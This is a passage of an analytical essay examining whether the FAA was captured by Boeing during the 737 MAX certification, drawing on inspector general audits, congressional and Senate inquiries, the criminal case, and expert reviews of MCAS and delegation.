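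The description mattered because the FAA used it to decide where to focus its review, a reliance very close to informational capture. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes a follow-up report in which the inspector general explained that the FAA depends on manufacturers to identify significant design changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. FAA staff focused on areas they considered riskier, including the engines and the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

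MCAS took its signal from one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Safety engineers rate each possible failure by how bad its consequences would be, and a worse rating requires the failure to be less likely and the design to have more backup. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), a single sensor was acceptable because Boeing had not rated the risk as catastrophic. That rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would counter an unwanted activation within four seconds. In a revised hazard assessment in 2016, Boeing concluded that the event would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds, because the pilot could no longer regain control. Boeing did not send this assessment to the FAA.

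In a separate analysis, Boeing rated a failed angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but accepted the risk because it judged the failure extremely unlikely. Boeing considered that analysis "an internal document only". The FAA never received it and, as the inspector general noted, was not required to review it.

Boeing's unit members noticed problems. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft, one of them asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into it, decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Another member asked how false angle-of-attack data would affect the system, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. Neither question reached the FAA. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft after the crashes, it put MCAS's use of a single sensor first on its list of safety issues and repeated MCAS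 commands second.

Also in 2016, Boeing made the change that did most to make MCAS dangerous. It had designed the system for high-speed stalls. To cover low-speed stalls as well, it greatly increased the system's power to push the nose down and allowed it to activate in a part of normal flight. The FAA's test pilots knew about this by the summer, but the engineers reviewing the system's safety and the official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not.

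The FAA therefore had the information, but not in the office that needed it. This complicates the claim that Boeing simply hid the change, and the inspector general blamed poor communication "both between Boeing and FAA, as well as within FAA". Boeing's safety assessments reached the agency in November 2016 and January 2017. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment recommended granting Boeing's request to take over oversight of MCAS. He later told the inspector general's staff that he had not been aware of the extra power at the time.

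The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that it delegated final approval only late in the process, and Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* confirms that the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS, were among the 87% delegated by 2016. The FAA's defenders can fairly point out that it did not hand MCAS over at the start. But the agency held the plan for years without learning how the system worked, which weakens the idea that retaining a plan protects the public. Its engineers did not make their own detailed analysis until January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash, and several of them said it was the first time anyone had given them "a full picture of how MCAS worked".

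### The practical case for delegation

The FAA could not have done all the certification work on the MAX itself, so MCAS does not show that it should have. The project involved 91 plans and 201 changes, and the agency had about two dozen engineers for the whole of Boeing. The share delegated on the MAX was not unusual either, so it is not evidence that Boeing got special treatment. The House committee cites FAA data, reported by the inspector general, showing that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

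The history of MCAS even offers an argument for delegation. Company engineers are supposed to notice problems that government engineers would miss, and on the MAX they did. Unit members asked the right questions, about false sensor data and repeated activation. But once their colleagues had explained a doubt away, they had no reliable way to raise it with the FAA. A defender of delegation could reasonably argue for giving them one and leaving the certification work at Boeing.

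Defenders also appeal to the safety record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% over twenty years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told foreign regulators in May 2019, "90 million flights, 7 billion passengers. We've had one fatality."

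Elwell's figure covers only American airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes and is a poor test of how well the FAA approves designs for the rest of the world. It reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control as well as the quality of designs. The ODA was not fully in place for roughly the first half of those twenty years, so some of the credit belongs to the older system, in which the FAA chose the designees itself.

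The House committee's staff point out that the FAA grounded two Boeing models developed under the ODA, the MAX and the 787. The 787's lithium batteries caught fire in January 2013, and US accident investigators found that Boeing's assessment had left out the worst effects of a battery failure. Neither the ODA unit members nor the FAA had noticed the omission. Two models are too few to calculate a rate of groundings, and the committee's staff did not blame every fault on delegation.

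In February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate, three unions representing FAA engineers, inspectors and other staff also warned that the Seattle office was "focused on meeting Boeing certification needs" and put few resources into oversight. They objected to a plan to shift effort from checking designs before approval to auditing them afterwards, because a later audit was unlikely to find an unsafe feature. Unions have an interest in keeping their members' work, so their claims call for some caution, but the MAX soon supported their point about later audits.

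### Signatures and reasons

The ODA rule requires the company to keep, for each approval, the data submitted and the documents behind the unit member's decision. The company must also keep a list of members, their qualifications and a sample of each signature. Together with the FAA's own papers, these records are enough to establish who found that a part complied, on what evidence and when. They can also reveal an omission, such as a hazard assessment that Boeing revised but did not send to the FAA.

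Between late 2013 and November 2016, the number of certification plans delegated to Boeing rose by 51, but the increase alone doesn't show why. The FAA's engineers may have settled the difficult questions and delegated the routine work that remained, as the system intends, or they may have been short of time, as the office's workload forecast suggests. They may also have come to trust Boeing too much, or a manager may have pressured them. Only the last two explanations would suggest regulatory capture, but in all four cases the records would show the same transfer of plans from the FAA to Boeing.

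Checking whether everyone followed the procedure does not help much either. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. To learn why, the inspector general's staff had to question people. The engineer who recommended delegating MCAS to Boeing could tell them what he had not known at the time, information that certification forms do not require.

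## What Congress and prosecutors found in compelled evidence

Investigators in Congress and at the Justice Department read private messages that Boeing employees probably never expected an outsider to see. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, so a company knows that a request for its emails may be followed by an order. Prosecutors can also compel evidence, and can threaten a company with conviction. These inquiries had the best chance of establishing what Boeing intended, which is the part of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture that outsiders find hardest to prove.

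### The House inquiry and its authors

The House Transportation Committee opened an 18-month investigation within days of the Ethiopian crash. It held five hearings and sent 23 letters, 12 of them requests for records. Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others supplied an estimated 600,000 pages. Committee staff conducted about two dozen official interviews, including transcribed ones with Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, and Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety.

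The staff grouped their findings under five themes: Boeing was under commercial pressure to hurry and cut costs, it made bad assumptions about MCAS and pilots, it concealed information, its unit members had a conflict of interest, and it had influence over the FAA's managers. Only the last two are directly about the regulator's independence, since the first three could also be true if the FAA was honest and Boeing had misinformed it.

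Democratic staff wrote the report without Republican staff, CBS News noted. The committee's leading Republicans had already taken a different view. Sam Graves, the most senior of them and a pilot, warned at a 2019 hearing that "jumping to conclusions" would erode confidence in American aviation, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP lawmakers warn against ‘jumping to conclusions’ on 737 MAX crashes*. In mid-2020 he and his colleague Garret Graves responded to the inspector general's timeline in a statement printed by AJOT, a transport trade journal. They said the FAA had followed its certification process and had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to re-evaluate. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, similarly denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could be improved, Good Morning America reported.

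The two parties disagreed less about the facts than this suggests. Both accepted that the FAA had followed its procedures. The Republicans concluded that some assumptions needed correcting, while the Democrats concluded that a system that could approve this aircraft under those procedures was "fundamentally flawed". Two weeks after the report came out, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, introduced a certification reform bill with both Republicans.

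Partisanship probably affected the report's language more than its evidence. The committee published interview transcripts and other records with it, so readers can check many of the quotations. The Democrats also had no obvious party interest in the result, since most of the certification work took place under President Obama. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, represents Washington state, where many of Boeing's workers live. The report's conclusion of "regulatory capture," however, is an interpretation that no Republican signed.

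### What unit members did not pass on

The committee's staff documented four instances on the MAX in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests. These included the 2013 meeting about how to describe MCAS and the unanswered questions of 2016. A third instance concerned the simulator session in 2012, more than four years before the FAA approved the aircraft, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. Four unit members knew about the result, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

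The fourth involved a cockpit alert meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The FAA had certified the alert as a standard feature, but it did not work on most of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering aircraft. A unit member who also knew did not inform the FAA.

The staff acknowledged that some of this broke no rule. Boeing, for instance, had no duty to hand over the simulator result. That makes the silence more worrying in one respect, because an auditor checking whether unit members had followed their manual could have found nothing wrong. But it is hard to tell from four instances how the system usually worked. Boeing's unit was very large, and the investigators were looking for failures on an aircraft that had crashed twice, so they had little reason to report cases where a unit member called the FAA about a problem and got it fixed.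 Boeing's 2016 survey of its unit members, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, is better evidence of how common pressure was.

The faulty alert is also evidence of how the FAA oversaw Boeing. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told DeFazio in July 2019 that Boeing had been required to deliver working alerts because they were part of the approved design. In September 2020 the committee's staff complained that the FAA had still not held Boeing to account. Agencies are often slow, and a penalty might still have followed, but the FAA could not explain the delay by ignorance or a difficult technical judgement, because its own head had said that Boeing broke the requirement.

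### Managers who overruled specialists

The committee's most direct evidence of capture came from FAA employees. Several career officials documented cases in which FAA specialists judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and contrary to regulations, but managers sided with Boeing. One case concerned lightning protection on the 787, so the complaint extended beyond the MAX. The staff thought some of these decisions appeared to violate the FAA's own regulations or guidance.

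A manager may overrule an engineer for reasons other than favouring the company, because specialists can be too cautious, and when they disagree, somebody has to decide. Showing bias would require knowing how often managers overruled specialists in Boeing's favour, how often they backed them against Boeing, and whether smaller manufacturers got the same treatment. The committee collected cases that aggrieved officials had recorded. This is a reasonable way to find misconduct, but it doesn't reliably show how common the misconduct was. Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture requires regulation to favour the industry "consistently or repeatedly". The cases make such a pattern plausible, but they cannot establish how regular it was.

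Still, the committee could read the specialists' objections and ask them what had happened, which ICAO's auditors could not easily have done.

### The price of simulator training

Boeing's internal papers reveal much more about its motives. The company wanted the FAA to require only "Level B" training for the MAX, which pilots of older 737s could complete with documents and a computer. Required simulator practice could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. If Boeing had owed Lion Air the full amount on each of the 201 planes the airline ordered in 2011, the total would have been about $200 million.

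The goal of avoiding simulator training influenced the design. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate that can be compared with the measured speed, as Boeing had done on the 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because the change might have made that training necessary. Boeing also decided that year to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because it worried that a "new function" might mean more training.

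In March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The House investigators, though critical of Boeing, wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request, so the timing does not establish that Boeing made the request to hide the redesign.

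Congress and prosecutors found plenty of other evidence of haste. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, which Leverkuhn called an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one avionics test programme to save money. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Pierson testified that he later suggested pausing production, as the military would have ordered, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. This evidence shows why Boeing would have wanted a compliant regulator, but it does not prove that Boeing had one, because a regulator can still decide on the merits when a company lobbies for cheap training.

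Nearly all of this evidence existed before the first crash. In October 2013, four months after Boeing's meeting about how to describe MCAS, the same House committee's aviation subcommittee held a hearing on the FAA's certification process. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, an official from Congress's audit office testified that FAA staff had struggled to keep up with changes in the industry, and a union president said the agency's oversight was insufficient. The committee had the power to demand Boeing's papers then, but it did not know what to ask for until after the two crashes. It had no particular reason to suspect that the minutes of one design meeting were worth reading, and a general search through a manufacturer's correspondence would have been expensive and politically difficult.

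### Between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive and ran a formal risk assessment, but it let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, DeFazio said that Boeing and the FAA had both "gambled with public safety" between the accidents. His staff used similar words as a heading for their account of the risk assessment.

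This decision is in some ways a better test of the FAA than the original certificate. The agency's engineers had not understood MCAS in 2017, but by early 2019 they had analyzed it in detail themselves, so ignorance is a weaker excuse. The FAA had to decide whether to impose a large and certain cost on Boeing and its customers to avoid an uncertain danger.

To justify waiting, the FAA could point out that pilots now knew about the fault, and that the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had survived it by switching off the electric trim. But that crew had help from a third pilot, who was riding in the spare cockpit seat and recognised what was happening. Fortune (2024) reported that the Ethiopian pilots also knew about the software and still could not control the aircraft. The decision to wait does not by itself show whether the FAA was worried about Boeing's sales or honestly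 overestimated what a warning to pilots would achieve.

### The Senate's whistleblowers

In December 2020, after a 20-month inquiry, the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, published a report based on information from 57 whistleblowers. The whistleblowers described poor training at the FAA, retaliation against people who reported problems, and managers who undermined their own inspectors to please the companies the agency regulated. Wicker was a Republican, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaints about the FAA as a Democratic project.

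Wicker asked to interview 21 FAA employees, but his staff interviewed only nine, and three of the others left the agency before the staff could speak to them. The FAA did not answer, or only partly answered, more than half of his requests for information. The committee blamed lawyers at the Department of Transportation, who controlled the release of documents, and said that the level of cooperation "at times has bordered on obstructive". Much of the report therefore relies on information that people volunteered. That information may be skewed toward complaints, because whistleblowers often have a grievance and satisfied inspectors rarely contact a Senate committee, but the staff said that documents and interviews supported the great majority of the allegations.

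The Senate inquiry focused on airlines rather than certification of the MAX. One was Southwest, which bought 88 used aircraft between 2013 and 2017 and put them into service based on deficient paperwork. Inspectors warned their managers repeatedly over several years. In October 2019 the head of the FAA's internal audit office urged Dickson to ground the aircraft that nobody had yet inspected, but Dickson gave the airline more time. The Senate staff also described FAA managers in Hawaii who refused to support inspectors against small tour and charter operators.

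These cases strengthen the charge that FAA managers were too deferential to industry, but they weaken the idea that Boeing's national importance explains it, since one case involved a helicopter company in Hawaii with no such importance. If managers deferred to operators of every size, the agency's habits, such as its preference for voluntary compliance, may explain the deference better than any one firm's power.

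The Senate report includes a whistleblower's allegation about a simulator test held during the work to return the MAX to service. The test was meant to measure how quickly pilots would respond to an MCAS failure, because Boeing's safety case had assumed four seconds. According to the whistleblower, Boeing officials told the two FAA pilots beforehand to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the switch that counters the unwanted movement. One pilot, from the FAA's certification office, reacted in about four seconds. The other, from the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which assesses what training pilots need, took about 16 seconds.

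An FAA inspector then informally tested three randomly selected airline crews in a simulator of the older 737, which did not have MCAS. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a similar fault. The Senate staff concluded that Boeing and the FAA had fixed the result of the official test in advance and appeared to be covering up important information.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A second FAA employee confirmed the account of the official test, but when the staff questioned the person they understood to be the slower pilot, the department's lawyers would not let the employee answer. The report also dates the test both to July 2019 and to more than a year after the second crash, which cannot both be right. If Boeing's officials did prompt both pilots, the prompting failed with one of them, who took 16 seconds to respond, and that was strong evidence against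 the four-second assumption. Boeing seems to have interfered with a test that should have been blind, but it is less certain that the FAA had agreed to the result.

In May 2019, Boeing's representatives had told the Senate staff that the crashes were largely the fault of inexperienced pilots and would probably never have happened with crews trained in the United States. But none of the crews in the informal test, who were in training at an FAA-regulated airline operation, met Boeing's assumption either.

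Several whistleblowers alleged that senior FAA managers had settled on Level B training for the MAX before anyone evaluated the aircraft, which would be close to proof of capture if true. One described a telephone call in which a senior official gave instructions to that effect. The committee obtained an email recording the claim, but the employee who had supposedly taken the call did not recall the details, and the staff could not substantiate the claim. Two FAA employees familiar with the work of the board that set the training requirements called it professional and diligent, and said they knew of no pressure from management. The staff asked to interview the board's chair, but the FAA did not make her available.

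Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, succeeded Wicker as the committee's chair and issued a second report in December 2021 that focused on the oversight of manufacturers. According to Whistleblower Network News, the report's seven whistleblowers, including a senior Boeing engineer and an FAA engineer, saw fundamental problems in safety oversight. In a letter that accompanies the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Cantwell asked the FAA to review their concerns and make the necessary changes. Seven people are a small sample, but engineers from both the company and the regulator made compatible complaints, and neither group had an obvious reason to favor the other.

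### The criminal case

The Justice Department, by contrast, described the FAA as Boeing's victim. On 7 January 2021 it charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a case while the company meets certain conditions. The agreement (Justice Department, 2021) describes how two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS, and Boeing admitted responsibility. The settlement came to $2.5 billion, according to Fortune, of which only $243.6 million was the fine.

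Boeing blamed two low-level employees. Prosecutors took a fairly similar view. According to PubKGroup's summary, they did not consider the concealment pervasive because it seemed to be the work of specific individuals, so they did not require an independent monitor. This is hard to reconcile with the House committee's account, in which the wish to avoid simulator training was present throughout the programme. But Boeing and the prosecutors had negotiated the agreed facts, and both had reasons to keep them narrow.

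Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only one of the two to face trial. Prosecutors relied on his messages to colleagues, especially one saying that he had unknowingly misled regulators, although the word "unknowingly" fitted the defence's case at least as well as their own. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the changes to MCAS, and that Boeing and FAA officials were using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

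Boeing's admission still stands after the acquittal, since the jury had to decide only whether prosecutors had proved wire fraud by one man. But the acquittal does make it harder to tell where the deception occurred. If the engineers changed MCAS without telling Forkner, he could have given the FAA false information in good faith, and the FAA would have been just as badly informed without anyone lying to it directly.

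If Boeing's employees deliberately deceived the FAA, that is partial evidence against the claim that Boeing had captured the agency, as is the concealment of the simulator result. The employees apparently thought that the training evaluators would demand more training if they understood MCAS, which suggests that this part of the agency was still doing its job. Deception is also hard to reconcile with the allegation that senior officials had fixed the training level in advance, because Boeing would then have had much less to gain by misleading anyone.

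At the FAA, evaluators assessed training, engineers in another office reviewed the design, and managers above them settled disputes. Boeing could have had sympathetic managers there and still needed to keep awkward facts from the evaluators. The case files were unlikely to settle whether both were true, because prosecutors had to show that Boeing had interfered with the FAA's lawful work, and evidence that the FAA had been complacent would mainly have helped the defence.

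The case against Boeing itself continued until 2026. In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing would pay $1.1 billion in fines and take remedial measures, and the department would drop the charge, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

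O'Connor reluctantly granted the dismissal in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Fortune (2025) reported, but he found no bad faith and held that he could not refuse just because he disagreed about the public interest. The department had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. That was a real risk after Forkner's acquittal, though it is also understandable that the families suspected the government of protecting an important company.

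In March 2026 the appeals court rejected the families' challenge. It held that their objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement, and ruled that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called this "a cruel judicial bait-and-switch", because the same court had told the families in 2023 that their challenge was premature. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing never faced a criminal trial, so its engineers and the FAA's managers were never cross-examined at one about what each had known.

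## What the expert reviews of 2019 and 2020 concluded

Several groups of aviation experts reviewed the 737 MAX certification to find out what the FAA should change, while congressional staff and prosecutors looked for wrongdoing. The expert groups disagreed about how much needed to change. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had been unable to judge Boeing's work on MCAS independently. Three months later a committee appointed by the transportation secretary called the certification system effective and advised the FAA to keep delegating. Both groups had talked to FAA staff and Boeing engineers.

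### The panels and their instructions

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review on 1 June 2019. Christopher Hart, who had chaired the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), led the panel's 28 members. They came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. The FAA asked the panel whether Boeing had shown that the flight control system complied with the rules, and how to improve the certification process. It did not ask about the rest of the aircraft or the return to service.

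The panel met in person for four weeks and spent two weeks on compliance documents that Boeing held. It made 12 main recommendations, with many smaller ones under them. Its charter did not require consensus, so the panel could include a recommendation that not every member supported.

Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, gave her Special Committee a broader subject, the FAA's certification process as a whole, with the MAX as the main example. Lee Moak, an airline captain, and Darren McDew, a retired air force general, chaired the five-member committee. The U.S. Department of Transportation Special Committee's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) calls the committee's approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and says that its task was to "collect and analyze information, not find fault". The members had to agree on the text. They heard from trade associations, unions,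 US agencies, an airline, and manufacturers including Boeing and Airbus. Their list of presenters includes the joint panel, but no foreign regulator in its own right and no group representing the victims' families.

The NTSB took part in both foreign accident investigations because the aircraft was American. It told the Senate that it neither sets operating standards nor certifies anything, so it has no stake in the certificate. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) makes seven recommendations about how Boeing and the FAA had expected pilots to behave when something failed, a narrower subject than either panel's.

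### A system that nobody assessed as a whole

The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, which covers only changed parts and the areas they affect. MCAS now depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing had not changed the sensors and none of its changes affected them, so the rule did not require anyone to re-examine them. The panel recommended extending the rule to areas "affecting a change".

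Many of Boeing's documents for the MAX were revisions of documents for the older 737. The description and safety analyses of MCAS were scattered among several of them, which made the system harder to understand. Boeing had analysed the system's failures using revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. It added low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the changes made after revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case. According to the NTSB, pilots did re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after Boeing expanded MCAS, and the hazard's rating stayed the same.

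One of the calculations also troubled the Joint Authorities Technical Review. For a "hazardous" MCAS failure, the analysis had to reach a probability of one in ten million. It did so by multiplying the chance that the system would fail by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range at the time:

P(system failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so P(system failure) ≤ 10⁻⁴

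With that credit, the system could fail a thousand times as often and still pass. The panel said that taking the credit was not a standard industry approach, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

Like the inspector general, the panel found that the FAA had only fragmentary knowledge of MCAS. The panel believed that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, the formal record that a regulator and a manufacturer use to settle an open question. MCAS moved the stabiliser to change how the control column felt, a use that the regulations were not written to cover. An issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

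That is a judgement in hindsight, by people who knew that both flights had crashed, though some of them make such decisions as part of their jobs. If they were right, the FAA's engineers were willing to challenge Boeing but lacked the information to do it. This fits informational capture, or plain deception, much better than a regulator that had stopped caring.

The Special Committee agreed with more of this than its conclusions suggest. It found that communications had sometimes been fragmented and that nobody had required or presented an assessment of the total risk in operation. But it also described MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which had flown safely for 200 million hours on the older 737, though elsewhere it called MCAS new software. Boeing's staff had settled on much the same description as the committee's first one in 2013, because they feared extra scrutiny. The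 Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing should have highlighted MCAS to the FAA as novel, because it differed in important ways from the earlier version on Boeing's military tanker.

The committee relied on briefings from the FAA and Boeing, along with site visits and research, for its chapter on the MAX. Reviewers who learn about a system largely from the company that built it and the agency that approved it can end up adopting their view of it.

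### What pilots were supposed to do

The reviews came closest to agreement on pilot response. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS command, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately and follow the procedures they had memorised. On that basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major" for normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic".

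Boeing had tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that might cause this movement, so the test pilots did not face the failure's other effects. On the accident flights, the pilots had to recognise the stabiliser movement while the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

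The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the four-second response time to FAA guidance for test pilots, which tells them to allow time for recognising a failure, often one second, and then three more seconds before they respond. Test pilots know exactly which failure is coming, but manufacturers had used this test instruction to predict how quickly ordinary crews would respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

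The panel found no studies to support the figures. It traced the three seconds back to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and cited FAA and NASA research in which pilots took far longer. The guidance also required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was less than one second, so they could assume exactly one second, an optimistic figure, without justifying it. Relying on pilots as the main protection also went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design, which put removing a hazard first.

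The rule's age suggests neglect at least as strongly as its generosity to manufacturers suggests capture. In another example the panel gave, an advisory group had recommended changes to the main rule on system safety in 2001, and the FAA had still not adopted them, which left manufacturers free to use what the panel called "geriatric guidance". The eighteen-year delay could reflect industry resistance or slow rulemaking at the FAA, and the panel did not look into which.

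The NTSB wanted the FAA to require more robust ways of checking assumptions about pilots, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The NTSB also asked for diagnostic tools to help crews see which of several alerts mattered most. It was concerned about more than the MAX, because manufacturers were still using the same process for other designs. The Special Committee accepted that several of the old assumptions might no longer hold, and recommended tests with multiple failures and with pilots like those who would eventually fly the aircraft.

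### Did the aircraft comply?

The Special Committee found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process, and Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, wrote that the single-sensor design met every requirement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, however, could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance with a rule on autopilots, given that the MAX's autopilot did not disconnect when the stall warning activated. It also could not rule out that MCAS and related functions were, in effect, a stall protection system. If they were, accepted guidance would not allow a single failure to trigger them. The panel asked the FAA to check both points.

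If the panel's suspicion was right, an outside auditor could have pointed to a broken rule before the crashes, but only someone with detailed knowledge of stall testing would have noticed that the rule might apply.

### The case for delegation

The Special Committee made the fullest defence of delegation in any of these reviews. It objected to the phrase "self-certification". The committee believed that company engineers who act for the FAA increase the number of experts checking the design.

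Much of the argument concerns how the FAA should use its time. The agency's certification service had about 1,340 staff, who monitored every US-designed aircraft in service around the world. Between 2013 and 2017, the service also issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates and 10,340 approvals for new parts, among many other tasks. If the same people had to make every routine finding, they would have less time for new and dangerous features, and applications would pile up. The committee saw this delay as a safety problem too, because airlines would wait longer for safety equipment and for new models to replace ageing ones.

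More money would not fully solve this. FAA engineers often come from industry but lose touch with the latest technology once they leave, while a company's engineers work with it every day. The committee reported that experts in both the FAA and industry believed a system relying entirely on government staff would fall behind, even if it grew.

The committee also described safeguards. An engineering unit member needs eight years of experience, and the unit's administrator needs five years of work with the FAA. Members can report pressure over budgets and schedules through an anonymous online tool, and the FAA audits the unit in detail every two years. The FAA always keeps some decisions for itself, such as exemptions and special conditions for novel designs.

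In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained about delegation, saying "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The NTSB's chairman replied that the known problems generally lay in how the FAA had carried out delegation, not in the idea itself. Congress kept the system, and in 2012 and 2018 it told the FAA to delegate more. Canada and Europe also delegate. The committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a completely new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and reported that the experts consistently said no. It warned that dismantling the system could destroy the collaboration and expertise behind a very good safety record.

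This is a strong case against abolishing delegation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted much of it. The panel said that the amount of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is properly engaged. The committee thought the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately, but the panel thought the agency had known too little about MCAS, and played too small a part in certifying it, to assess Boeing's proposals independently.

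The panel concluded that a staff shortage in the FAA's Seattle office may have left too few specialists working on the MAX. It wanted the FAA to have enough experienced staff that the agency would never delegate a finding simply because it had nobody to make it.

The review also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members. The FAA office had interviewed members, and had already made a finding about pressure and required Boeing to correct the problem. Under Boeing's procedures, a member with a doubt first had to try to settle it inside the unit. Members could contact the FAA's engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. These rules might well discourage an engineer who was worried about a colleague's design from calling the FAA.

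The panel did not report how many members felt pressure or how severe it was, so "signs" is probably the right word. The Special Committee acknowledged that commercial priorities could conflict with safety, and asked the FAA and industry to address "potential undue pressure". But it was confident in the unit's independence mainly because of the rules meant to protect it, while the panel cited evidence that those rules had not fully worked.

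Politicians took from the committee's report what suited them. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said that this "unbiased, expert review" dispelled the idea of a broken system, in a statement in Air Freight News' *Senators Sam Graves & Garret Graves comment on expert review* (2020). The day after the report came out, Maria Cantwell wrote to Chao that it "falls short", according to the heading of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020). Peter DeFazio was more polite, saying that he would take the recommendations into account but that his own investigation had already found several points where certification failed, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*.

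### The accident investigators and the pilots

The two countries that investigated the crashes examined certification as part of finding out why the aircraft had crashed. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) summarised the KNKT's finding that shortcomings in design and certification combined with poor maintenance and pilot errors. The KNKT's criticisms of the certification were close to the joint panel's. The Ethiopian report also blamed the design, and led to the dispute with American and French investigators over the pilots' part in the second crash.

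The flight data the NTSB described in 2019 partly support both sides. The Ethiopian captain partly countered the first MCAS command and fully countered the second. The crew then discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim, and apparently used them, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Judging by the data, somebody had switched the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and the nose dropped.

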